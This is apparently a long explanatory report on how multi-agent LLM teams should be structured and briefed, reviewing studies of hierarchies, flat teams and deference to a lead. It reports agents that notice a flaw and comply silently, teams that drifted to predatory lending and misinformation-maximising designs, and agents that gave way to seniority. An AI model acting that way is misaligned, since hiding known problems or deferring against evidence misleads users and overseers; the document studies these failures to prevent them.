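In the flat team, every agent moves to the average, 50%, so they all agree but have no reason to prefer either plan. If each one tosses a coin, all five choose the same plan only once in 16 tries. In the hierarchy, the other four agents move to the leader's 90%. If each agent then picks A with 90% probability, all five choose A about 59% of the time, and the team starts earning points right away.

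Plan B is better, but each time the team earns 6 points from A, its confidence in A rises. An agent that tries B alone earns nothing because the other four are still on A, so its experience counts against B. Koçak and colleagues call this entrapment, meaning that the hierarchy settles on a mediocre answer so quickly that it stops searching. The sales team whose lead believes in dollars is in a similar position.

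Agachan and colleagues warn that two parts of the theory don't apply to language models. In the theory, members of a flat group all communicate at once, while language-model agents usually work one after another and read what earlier agents have written. Members also change their beliefs when the leader influences them, while a language model may comply without changing its beliefs. If so, a worker that is following the plan may still be able to report evidence against it, and the lead might get that evidence by asking.

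### What 260 configurations say about dividing the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether teams beat single agents on jobs that require many steps. The current version of the study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of one model, one benchmark and one team structure. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the strongest. The five structures were:

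- a single agent that does the whole job;
- an independent team, whose workers never communicate and whose reports an aggregator joins without comparing them;
- a centralised team, in which a lead divides the job, directs the workers over several rounds and combines their results;
- a decentralised team, whose members debate with each other until they reach a consensus;
- a hybrid team, with a lead and some direct contact between workers.

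Every structure had the same tools, task prompts and total budget of reasoning tokens. The comparison therefore avoids the main doubt about Anthropic's 90.2% figure for its Research system, where the team could use far more tokens than the single agent. But the budget was only about 4,800 tokens per trial, and a team sharing so few tokens may look worse than one with a larger budget.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
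| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent | Analyse companies from filings and news | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts across many web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workbench | Do office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft | Craft items in Minecraft, step by step | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

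On a sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, the single agent scored 34.4% and the centralised team 27.8%. Kim and colleagues report relative changes, so their 80.8% gain is the centralised team's rise from 34.9% to 63.1% on Finance Agent, and their 70.0% loss is the independent team's fall from 56.8% to 17.0% on PlanCraft. Averaged equally over the six benchmarks, the single agent scored about 45.5% and the centralised team 44%. Under these conditions, adding a lead did not improve the average score, though it helped a great deal on Finance Agent.

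The traces suggest why. On Finance Agent, the lead assigned regulatory news to one worker, company filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, and none had to wait for the others. On PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used tokens the team needed for reasoning.

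The single agent averaged 7.2 turns, the decentralised team 26.1, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. A lead saves time only when workers can run in parallel, and otherwise it slows the team down.

#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts performance from measured properties of the model, the task and the team. The regression predicts that extra agents help less as the single agent's score rises, and that they reduce performance once the single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule held for 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

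The 45% threshold is a useful but imprecise rule of thumb. The calculation divides the formula's coefficient for the number of agents (0.040) by the size of its interaction with the single agent's score (0.236). The 95% interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. Some of the averages in the table are also exceptions to the rule. A decentralised team improved on a single agent that already solved 62.9% of Workbench, and a team with a lead did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, even though the single agent's score was well under the threshold.

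The interaction that produces the saturation threshold is not significant after correcting for having only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding because the single agent's score remains significant after that correction, but this is the score's own effect, which is positive. It means roughly that, as one would expect, teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well on.

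The formula's overall fit is also weak. In cross-validation, where the researchers fit it on some configurations and test it on others, it explains 37.3% of the variation in performance (R² = 0.373). A version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so measuring how teams coordinate adds very little. With another measure of model ability, the fit rises to 41.3%. The formula is better at ranking structures, and it picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, against 20% for a random choice. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so a developer with a new kind of job should run a small test before relying on the formula.

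#### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues also give every structure an error amplification factor: 17.2 for the independent team, 7.8 for the decentralised, 5.1 for the hybrid, 4.4 for the centralised and 1.0 for the single agent. Banu set the independent and centralised figures beside a theoretical bound. The factor of 17.2 can't mean that a team without a lead gives 17 times as many wrong answers as one agent. The single agent fails 53.4% of tasks in the study's summary, so even a team that failed every task would give only about 1.9 times as many.

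These trace-level factors estimate how much extra work the agents did because their coordination failed, based on the tokens in each run's trace (the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and outputs). Kim and colleagues also define a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. For instance, the independent team fails 63.0% of tasks in the same summary, 1.18 times the single agent's rate.

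The trace-level amplification factor for extra work was 4.4 for the team with a lead, about a quarter of the independent team's 17.2, but the difference in wrong answers was far smaller. The factor also didn't predict performance once the regression accounted for the other measures (p = 0.658). Banu's bound applies to a ratio of failure probabilities, so neither figure can confirm or refute it.

#### Nobody checks the lead

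In the centralised design, the lead cross-checks each worker's reasoning before combining the results. Kim and colleagues credit this step with containing errors, and their breakdown by error type makes the claim plausible. The rate of logical contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7% in the baseline to 9.1% with a lead, and the rate of omitting facts the agents had already established fell from 15.8–25.2% to 8.3%.

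A lead can find both kinds of fault by comparing the reports, but it can't find its own false premise that way. Kim and colleagues describe no role that checks the lead. They also didn't plant errors in the lead, so their results measure only the errors it catches, not those it spreads.

In one of their side experiments, on BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak lead outscored teams with a strong lead and weak workers in all three model families. A developer who can afford only a few calls to an expensive model might therefore use them for the workers. But this evidence comes from only one benchmark, and a weak lead presumably has a higher q.

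### An experiment on the power to send work back

An authority link is a rule that lets one agent reject another's output and make it revise. Most comparisons of teams change the prompts, roles and tools along with the structure, so they can't isolate the effect of this rule. Agachan and colleagues tried to change only the authority link.

The agents had to write a business report on a gaming laptop from its product specifications and Amazon reviews. Two teams each reported on the same 43 laptops, for a total of 86 runs. Each team had a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer, a Critic and a Manager, who worked from a shared page where each agent could read the earlier entries and add its own. The experimenters drew the model for each role at random from a pool that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used the same draw for both reports on a laptop.

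In the flat team, work passed once from the Researcher to the Analyst, the Writer and the Critic. The Manager could comment, but its instructions did not allow it to reject work or force anyone to redo it. In the hierarchical team, the Manager had "absolute authority to force a Loop-Back" and could send work back at most twice per run, with directions on what to fix. A worker that ignored the directions would have faced no penalty.

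The five language models that wrote the reports then scored every report from 1 to 5. Utility is the average of the scores for actionable advice, root-cause analysis and strategic depth, and Writing Clarity is the average of the scores for structure, coherence and conciseness.

| Measure (average per report) | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Strategic depth | 4.70 | 4.56 |
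| Conciseness | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The flat team did better on Utility (d = 0.42, p = 0.009) and on Writing Clarity (d = 0.34, p = 0.030), where d is the average difference within a pair of reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. In absolute terms, the gap in Utility was small, at less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The hierarchy used 51.5% more tokens and took 34.3% longer. Its authority didn't improve factual accuracy either, because 85 of the 86 reports restated every listed specification correctly, which left almost no room for improvement.

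#### What happened to the drafts

The Manager sent work back in 32 of the 43 hierarchical runs. Agachan and colleagues recovered every draft from the logs and compared them using text measures that don't depend on a judge. The hierarchical Writer's first draft was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary and hedging. In the 31 runs where the Writer revised, the second draft was 38 words longer and had about two more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000 words. The typical revision kept 88% of the earlier draft, leaving the analysis in place and adding qualifications to it.

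Each revision the Manager ordered was associated with a drop of 0.14 points in Writing Clarity. This is only a correlation, since the Manager may well have sent back the weaker drafts, and excluding the three runs that hit the revision limit halves the drop. In the 11 runs where the Manager never ordered a revision, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

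Hedging with "may" improves a report when the Writer has good reason to doubt a figure, and the word count doesn't distinguish such caution from evasion. Revision probably caused the whole loss in quality, since the first drafts matched the flat reports on text measures. This is unproven, though, because the judges scored only the final reports.

#### How far to trust the result

The judges agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.22 to 0.30 for Utility and 0.08 to 0.17 for Writing Clarity. Much of the disagreement comes from one harsh judge, which matters less when comparing paired reports, as long as the judge is harsh to both. All five judges favoured the flat team on Utility. The Writing Clarity result is less robust, because removing any one of three particular judges makes it non-significant at the 5% level.

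Two people who didn't know which team had written which report also compared 20 pairs. One preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in 7 of 19, excluding one tie. Together they chose the flat team's report in 21 of 39 comparisons, close to the half expected by chance. The language-model judges may share a bias against hedging that human readers don't have.

The teams also differed in more than authority. The hierarchical Manager read the whole shared page after every step, while the flat Manager saw only the latest output. The flat team's run ended after the Critic spoke, so no agent acted on the Critic's findings and the team in effect published its first draft. A team whose Writer can read the Critic's comments and decide which to accept would better test whether the problem is authority or revision itself. Agachan and colleagues propose a similar follow-up, in which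 peers negotiate without authority, and another in which a failed check triggers the revision.

Still, the Writer's behaviour matters when a lead may be mistaken. Suppose the lead of the sales report sees that worker 3 has converted yen into dollars and orders it to use the unconverted figures. If worker 3 responds as the Writer did, it will restore 150 million and add that exchange rates may affect the total, when a clear objection would be far more useful.

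### Why two other comparisons disagree

*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) found that flat teams do better than hierarchies, while *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that hierarchies usually do better. The two studies gave the lead different powers and defined flat teams differently.

Muralidharan and colleagues tested flat and hierarchical teams of small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about common sense, strategy, social reasoning and the recognition of hate speech. In the flat teams, three, five or seven agents answered separately, discussed the question for up to four rounds and then took a majority vote. In the hierarchical teams, a leader gave each worker tailored instructions, read the replies and decided the answer, and could overrule the majority.

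The flat team scored higher than the hierarchy in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. With Qwen, it answered 85% of the common-sense questions correctly, against 75% for the hierarchy. Muralidharan and colleagues report an average advantage of 5.3 points. This is statistically significant overall, but when they test each task separately, it is significant only for the common-sense and strategy questions. The accuracies they list for each model imply a different average gap, about 8 points, but both figures favor the flat team. They tested only short questions, and they suggest that hierarchies might do better on complex work with clear subtasks.

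Wang and colleagues organised agents like a company. Three executives plan the work and choose the skills it needs, a drafter and a reviewer produce an answer with help from a specialist if necessary, and a last layer writes the final answer and checks its format. In the flat version, agents with almost the same roles work as peers, sharing everything and interacting for up to three rounds.

| Benchmark | Model | Flat team | Hierarchy | Tokens saved by the hierarchy |
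| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage, some unanswerable) | GPT-5 mini | 28.8 | 63.4 | 79% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 31.1 | 63.1 | 75% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 44.8 | 77% |
| MuSiQue (questions that need several paragraphs) | GPT-5 mini | 50.3 | 69.0 | 60% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 48.4 | 57.6 | 52% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 | 32.6 | 76% |
| MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | GPT-5 mini | 62.5 | 64.8 | 46% |
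| | GPT-OSS-120B | 69.0 | 59.5 | 53% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 34.0 | 77% |

The hierarchy won seven of the nine comparisons and always cost less than the flat team. Agachan and colleagues found that a hierarchy costs more, but their flat team was an assembly line in which each worker acted once. Here, the flat team was seven peers who all read and answered each other. That uses many tokens, so almost any way of limiting the discussion would save some.

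The largest gains, on SQuAD 2.0, are probably due in part to the prompts. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, and the correct response is to decline. The hierarchy declined 19% to 37% of those questions under its default policy, the flat team at most 3%, and the single agent none. GPT-5 mini is a capable model, so an agent that never declined may not have been told that it could. The scoring also compares the words of the answer with a short reference answer, which rewards a last layer that trims the answer to the right form. Neither advantage has much to do with having a lead agent.

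Whether an agent can check the answer explains much of the disagreement. On SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, a reviewer can check the draft against the passage, and the hierarchy won every time. On MuSR, where the solver has to weigh hints in a story, the flat team won with two of the three models. Researchers can easily score the questions Muralidharan and colleagues used because they have definite right answers, but a leader deciding a common-sense question has no passage to consult. Its veto replaces several opinions with one, and the majority opinion is often better.

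This explanation is incomplete, because Workbench has clear pass and fail criteria and Kim and colleagues still found that the decentralised team did slightly better on it. The four studies also used different models and budgets, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of checking.

### Choosing a structure for a particular job

A lead saves time by settling questions that a group of peers would argue about. Any step that could correct the lead uses up some of that time, so whether to add one depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

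In the earlier example, the lead errs in 10% of jobs, each of five workers has a 10% chance of objecting, and the lead accepts objections half the time. Suppose that each worker must look for faults in the plan during a five-minute pause before the work starts, and that this raises each worker's chance of objecting to 30%. If the workers notice mistakes independently, the pause prevents about 2 bad jobs in every 100 and adds 500 minutes in total. It saves time overall if a bad job takes more than about four hours to repair. If the workers all notice or all miss the same mistakes, the pause prevents only 1 bad job in 100, and it saves time only if a repair takes more than about eight hours.

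A developer can decide in four steps:

1. **Test whether the job divides.** List the parts and mark every part that needs another part's result. If most of them do, use a single agent, because a PlanCraft-style chain of steps gains nothing from a team. If the parts are separate, run a single agent on about 100 jobs with known answers. A score well above 45% leaves a team little to add in quality, though it may still save time. A sample of 20 jobs is too small, since its margin of error is about 20 points in either direction.
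2. **Find out what the agents can check.** Where a test, a source document or a calculation can show that a part is wrong, let a failed check send the work back. Where only taste is at stake, let the lead assign work and comment on it, but don't let it order rewrites. If it must have that power, keep the first draft so that someone can compare the two.
3. **Put a price on delay.** A team answering a customer in a live chat can't spend five minutes on objections. A team preparing a quarterly report can.
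4. **Put a price on a shared error.** Ask what happens if every part rests on the same false premise. If the result is easy to undo, a fast lead with few checks is reasonable. If the team is about to pay money, delete data or publish figures, someone whom the lead can't overrule should be able to stop it, and that person or program needs the user's original request as well as the lead's brief.

The sales report is easy to divide because each national total needs only its own order file. A program can recompute the totals and reject wrong sums, but it can't catch the wrong currency. An hour's delay in a quarterly report does little harm, whereas a false total may reach investors. The developer should therefore appoint a lead to divide the work and assemble the report, but without the power to dismiss objections about the currency. Those should go straight to the user.

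## Briefing workers so that they question a flawed plan

Workers can carry out a bad plan for several reasons, and better wording in the brief removes only some of them. The lead's false sentence about dollars may have reached the finished sales report because the workers were too obedient, but there are other possible causes.

### Four reasons why a worker carries out a bad plan

The worker may lack the facts to question the plan, as worker 2 did with its unlabelled German file. In that case, its trace shows that nothing in its context window contradicted the plan.

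The worker may have the facts and not notice the problem. Suppose worker 3 adds up the Japanese orders, including the desk priced at 45,000, and reports 150 million dollars. The worker opened the file, so the trace contains the evidence, but neither its reasoning nor its report mentions the odd price.

A worker may notice a flaw in its brief and comply anyway. Worker 3 did this when it converted the yen and returned the figure without comment. The trace then includes a step that makes sense only if the worker doubted the brief, such as a division by 150, but the report doesn't mention the doubt. In other cases, the worker writes down its doubt in its reasoning and still follows the brief.

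The worker may instead object and the lead overrule it, as when Worker 4 reported three currencies and the lead left them out. The trace then contains a challenge followed by an unchanged plan, whether the lead argued against the challenge or ignored it.

In the earlier probability model, c is the chance that a worker objects to a flawed plan, and a is the chance that the lead corrects it. c can be low because the worker lacks the facts, misses the flaw, or notices it and complies anyway, and each cause needs a different remedy. a falls when the lead overrules workers' objections. A developer can tell these four causes apart by planting a false premise in a brief and then changing one thing at a time.

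| Reason | What to change after planting the false premise | Result that points to this reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lacks the facts | Add a file that contradicts the premise | The worker now objects |
| Does not notice | Keep the file and tell the worker to compare each premise with it | The worker now objects |
| Notices and complies | Ask a copy of the finished worker which statements in the brief it doubted | It names the premise, which its report never questioned |
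| Objects and is overruled | Insert a correct objection, with evidence, into the worker's report | The lead keeps the plan |

The test for silent compliance is the weakest, because asking the worker about a flaw may lead it to notice one it had missed. A workaround in the trace is better evidence that the worker saw the flaw and didn't report it. The developer should also run a version of each brief with a true premise, since a worker that objects to that version too is probably not checking anything.

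### An experiment on deference to authority

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong recommendation in a team of five medical agents that worked in sequence. The first agent added risk scores to a patient's record. The second applied clinical guidelines and recommended the correct treatment, Plan A. The third played a senior clinician with strong cognitive biases and recommended Plan B, which was wrong but looked safe. An auditor then checked for allergies, absolute contraindications and dosing errors, and a summariser issued the final plan.

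In one condition, the auditor and the summariser received no information about the senior clinician's standing. In the other, their prompts stressed the clinician's experience but also included a statement that authorities may be wrong. Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran each condition ten times. The agent team chose Plan B in all ten runs where the prompts stressed the clinician's experience, and in none of the others.

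The correct plan was already in the record, and the same agents preferred it when nobody mentioned seniority, so missing facts can't explain this result. The final choices alone don't show whether the auditor and the summariser saw the fault and gave way, or stopped looking for one.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues call the failure deterministic, but ten runs are too few to show that. Ten errors in ten runs are compatible with a true error rate of about 70%, and no errors in ten runs with a rate of about 30%. The difference between the conditions is still far too large to be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that the senior clinician was a colleague earlier in the chain and didn't write anyone's brief. The auditor's role also discouraged it from adding clinical reasoning, so it was poorly suited to raising objections.

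Because the disclaimer failed, a lead that attributes a premise to "our senior finance expert" probably can't undo the title's effect by adding that experts make mistakes. It's safer to leave the title out and give the evidence.

### How often agents give way, and whether better models do so less

Most related studies pair an agent with a human-style boss or colleague instead of a lead agent, so they are indirect evidence. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) gave agents the role of a senior associate at an audit firm. Each agent estimated a figure in a company's accounts, such as how much a manufacturer should set aside for unpaid customer debts. Someone then told it the estimate was too high or too low, without offering new evidence.

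Across twelve model settings, the agents changed their estimates when challenged by the engagement partner (their superior), a colleague of equal rank or a reviewer from another firm. In most settings they didn't when challenged by the client's finance chief. When the challenge came with a career benefit, they changed their estimates less and identified the offer as a threat to their independence. The cases have no correct answer, so Wang can measure how far the estimates moved but not whether they got worse. Still, an audit estimate shouldn't change merely because a superior dislikes it.

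If the lead answers a worker's objection with "No, these are dollars" and gives no source, the worker may well withdraw a correct challenge. The trace would then show an objection, an unsupported denial and a retraction, but a developer who looked for objections only in the final reports would find none.

Wang interprets the results with Herbert Simon's idea of a zone of acceptance, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without weighing their merits. On that account, a reviewer from another firm should have had little influence, since the reviewer has no authority over the agents. But the agents deferred to the reviewer too, so rank inside the team isn't the only reason they defer.

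In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models went along with a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time on average, and the rate didn't rise with the authority behind the norm. A casual remark from a few people worked about as well as an executive order. A lead therefore doesn't need to sound commanding for its workers to conform.

Other experiments did find effects of rank. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that a manager's authorisation sharply reduced agents' compliance with a rule across the models. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents were more likely to comply with unsafe requests when they had lower status than the person asking. The evidence suggests that agents often give way to a superior, but it doesn't support a single figure for c.

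Even without pressure, being part of a pipeline can stop an agent from raising a problem. Huang, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ambiguous travel and trading requests. On its own, the model asked for clarification every time. In four pipeline scenarios, each run three times, the agent that received the request never asked. In one scenario, it chose a particular Springfield without checking which one the user meant. In two of the four, the message it passed on no longer contained enough information for the next agent to recognise the ambiguity.

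More capable models aren't reliably better at objecting. *Everyone Conforms* found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its conformity (0.07, p = 0.87). With only eight models, however, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to reach significance, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one. In the earlier work Wang reviewed, larger models and models trained for reasoning resisted sustained pushback better, while training to align a model with human preferences made it give way more. But in Jia and colleagues' blind-trust experiment, GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more faithfully than DeepSeek-V3 did.

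*Everyone Conforms* found large differences between models, but capability didn't predict them. A developer therefore learns more about whether the intended model will question a flawed plan by planting flaws in its briefs than by reading its benchmark scores.

### Anthropic's study of AI organizations

A plan can also be flawed because of what it leaves out. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, compares single agents with teams running on the same model. It uses 12 tasks in which the profitable solution conflicts with an ethical one.

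Shen and colleagues gave ten of their twelve tasks to a simulated consultancy, in which managers, specialists and interns email each other and one agent writes a proposal for the client. They based these ten on enforcement actions by US federal agencies. They gave the other two to a software team, in which a project manager splits the job into tickets and coders approve each other's work. One of these is to build a news recommender that maximises views, using data in which false stories attract more views. The other is to produce a policy on treating patients who may have sepsis at low cost.

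With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics than the single agent. In the loan task, a bank wants to earn more from consumer lending. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of their study, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postal areas and offering them loans that refinance automatically. It scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

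A language model graded the consultancy proposals, but people who rated 74 of them blind also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals.

#### Do divided roles explain the gap?

Shen and colleagues draw two explanations from reading transcripts. One is that dividing the task narrows what each agent thinks about. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed to the proposal without considering ethics, while agents with broad roles raised concerns. Limits that the manager left out of a subtask tended to disappear, as the remark about currencies did from the sales briefs.

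The other explanation is that objections had no effect. Agents busy with their own subtasks ignored emails about ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. In the software team, one coder wrote an evaluation script that maximised misinformation and asked a second coder to approve it. The second had built a more balanced algorithm but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Its approval could reflect inattention or compliance.

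The evidence that dividing roles causes bad behavior is weaker than it appears from the transcripts. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and varied the mix of roles. If narrow jobs were the main cause, consultancies made up mostly of specialists should have behaved worse than balanced ones, but the mix made little difference. Behavior depended mainly on the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics.

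The ethics gap also depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to under 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to under 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the recommender task. With GPT-4.1, the gap was small because the single agents also scored low on ethics. Dividing the work therefore isn't enough to produce the gap, though it may contribute, since every team in the study divided the work somehow.

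A controlled test would keep the model and roles fixed and write the ethical limits into every narrow brief. If the gap closed, the problem was that the briefs had omitted those limits. If workers raised more concerns but the proposals stayed the same, the problem was how objectors were treated.

### What to put in the brief

Current guidance on writing briefs mostly aims at clarity. A delegation prompt in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for handing work to subagents, requires every brief to be self-contained. The grading rules of *SwarmBench* (2026) favour tasks that are concrete, bounded and actionable. These requirements are sensible, but the brief "Total the German orders; all amounts are in US dollars" meets all of them even if the currency is wrong, and its clarity may make the error harder to question.

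#### The goal and the assumptions

The lead should tell each worker the goal as well as the task, because a worker that knows only its task can't tell when the task no longer serves the goal. For example, a worker that knows the user wants one total across several countries has a reason to ask whether the amounts are comparable. The lead should also list its assumptions separately from the task and give a source for each one, preferably a quotation from the user or a file. If it can't find a source, it should write that it inferred the assumption. A program can check whether a quotation occurs in the user's message, which is much easier than checking whether the plan is right.

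The simplest way to convey the goal is to attach the user's original request, but this can lead workers to duplicate each other's work. Huang, Jiang and colleagues asked three workers and a task allocator to produce a market report for a coffee shop. Duplication generally increased when the workers saw the user's request as well as their assigned parts. In one setup, a language-model judge scored duplication at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 in three runs. The brief should therefore present the request as background and state which parts belong to other workers.

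#### An invitation to object

The brief should explicitly allow the worker to question the plan. Giving this permission worked well in the Challenger tests by Huang, Zhou and colleagues. It helps a worker that would otherwise comply with a flawed plan or overlook the flaw, but not one that lacks the facts to recognize it.

Permission to question a plan may work better if the agent gets it before any pressure arrives. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, agents were substantially better at resisting a manager's later order when they had a standing instruction that the paper calls an anti-adversarial mandate. The effect of stronger wording varied more by model. GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 responded about equally to "must" and to milder verbs, while Grok and DeepSeek were more sensitive to the difference. Making the invitation more emphatic is therefore unlikely to help every model.

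When the lead invites challenges, it should also ask for evidence and forbid workers to fix errors without reporting them. If worker 3 must report any conversion it makes, its report of the yen calculation will warn the lead about Germany. The lead should likewise have to cite a source when it rejects a challenge. Otherwise the worker may back down, as Wang's auditors did, or merely add qualifications, as Agachan and colleagues' Writer did under forced revision.

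#### A way to stop

A worker that finds a serious problem needs an option other than finishing the task. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding tool whose subagent prompts include stop conditions, such as stopping when the evidence is clear or when progress stalls. These conditions prevent endless searching, but they don't cover a worker that is making good progress from a false premise.

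A trading experiment by Huang, Jiang and colleagues shows why a general instruction to use judgment may not be enough. The user told a team of three agents never to sell in some runs, and in others to hold a stock because another company would buy the firm. Later news undermined these orders. The team's main objective was to protect the user's money, and obeying the order came second, yet it changed course early in only one of 12 runs. In the other runs, it tended to react only to overwhelming evidence, such as a halt in trading.

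A trader that ignores a client's order on its own would also be dangerous, so it should have paused and asked. Huang, Jiang and colleagues recommend setting evidence thresholds in advance that force a review of the strategy. For the sales report, the threshold could be any amount whose currency the worker can't confirm. The brief should also name who receives the worker's question. If only the lead receives it, and the lead already treats the amounts as dollars, the worker will probably get the same false statement back.

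#### Questions at the handoff

A team can also check briefs before workers act on them. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, whom to ask and what to ask.

They began by examining 824 records of agent runs and sorting the errors at handoffs into four types:

- Signal corruption (36.8%): a wrong fact, unit or intermediate result passes as true.
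- Data gap (29.1%): the message omits a necessary detail or condition.
- Referential drift (27.3%): agents use the same word for different things, or different words for the same thing.
- Capability gap (6.8%): the task goes to an agent that isn't suited to it.

The lead's sentence about dollars is a signal corruption that began as a data gap, when the summary dropped the user's remark.

Lin and colleagues first trained AgentAsk to imitate a stronger model's decisions about when to ask questions. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding a question if it removed the need for another and penalizing it if it didn't. Repeated questions received an extra penalty, and a correct final answer earned a further reward.

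The researchers added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The average score rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points in each system. With GPT-5 asking the questions instead, the gain was 4.4 to 4.7 points. The abstract reports improvements of up to 4.69% for AgentAsk, but in the results that figure is for GPT-5. On a set of school mathematics problems, though, AgentAsk was only a quarter of a point less accurate than GPT-5, and it added 8% to the running time and about 5% to the cost, compared with 29% and 34% for GPT-5.

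One question settled 82.5% of data gaps, compared with 58.3% of referential drifts and 49.5% of capability gaps. An error counted as settled if AgentAsk judged that no further question was needed, so some of the answers may have been wrong. The agents doing the tasks ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model that may make more handoff errors than current ones.

The bigger limitation here is that AgentAsk questions only agents in the team. On the sales job, it might ask the lead which currency the German file uses, and the lead would answer "dollars" because that is what it mistakenly believes. Lin and colleagues didn't plant false beliefs in a lead, so their gains are evidence about ordinary miscommunication. A version that could also question the user would be better at catching a lead's mistake.

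### The cost of false objections

AgentAsk is one of the few papers to measure how much needless questions hurt a team. On a set of programming problems, one of the four systems solved 79.0% without AgentAsk's clarifier and 83.6% with it. When Lin and colleagues trained the clarifier without the penalty for repeated questions, the system lost about half of that gain, scoring 81.3%, and running time rose by about 15%. With a clarifier trained only on whether the final answer was correct, the system scored 79.7%, barely better than with no clarifier, and the extra cost was about 70% higher than AgentAsk's.

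Inviting objections has a similar effect. Suppose the invitation raises each of five workers' chance of catching a bad plan from 10% to 30%, but also raises the rate of false objections to sound plans from 2% to 6%. If the workers act independently and 10 of every 100 plans are bad, they now flag about 8 bad plans instead of 4. They also flag about 24 sound plans instead of 9, so three out of four flagged plans are sound. The lead would then have good reason to ignore objections, which would lower a and waste the improvement in c.

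Now suppose the brief requires workers to quote a row or sentence with each objection, which keeps false objections at 2%. The lead then receives objections to about 8 bad plans and 9 sound ones, and can check each quotation quickly. These figures are invented, but the effect would probably be in the same direction in practice.

Requiring evidence has a drawback, because worker 2 has none. The brief should therefore let workers ask questions without proof and require evidence only for claims that the plan is wrong. It also shouldn't make workers as stubborn as possible. Leads are often right, and Wang notes in his review of earlier work that suppressing a model's tendency to agree can also make it worse at accepting new evidence.

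### The sales brief, rewritten

The original brief for worker 2 might have read: "Total the German orders for the quarter. All amounts are in US dollars. Return one figure." A better version is longer, but most of it can go to every worker unchanged:

> The user wants one sales total for the quarter, covering all national offices. Their first message is attached as background. Your task is to add up the completed orders in the German order file. Other workers are handling refunds and the other countries. I inferred, without a source, that the amounts are in US dollars. Check this against the file and the user's message before you start. If either contradicts it, say so at the top of your report and quote the row or sentence. Do not convert or correct any amount without saying so. If neither settles the currency, stop after adding up the amounts and return the total marked "currency unconfirmed",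 with one question for the user.

The harness should attach the user's first message from its stored copy, because the lead's version no longer includes the remark about currencies. From that message, worker 2 learns that the German office keeps its books in its own currency and can return 1 million euros. Worker 3 returns 150 million yen and quotes the price of the desk. The lead converts both amounts and reaches the correct total of 4.1 million dollars.

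If the attachment fails, worker 2 marks its total as unconfirmed instead of labeling it as dollars. Worker 1 does the same for the American orders, which is a false alarm because those are in dollars. The harness can combine the questions into one message asking which currency each office uses, so the false alarm takes the user almost no extra time.

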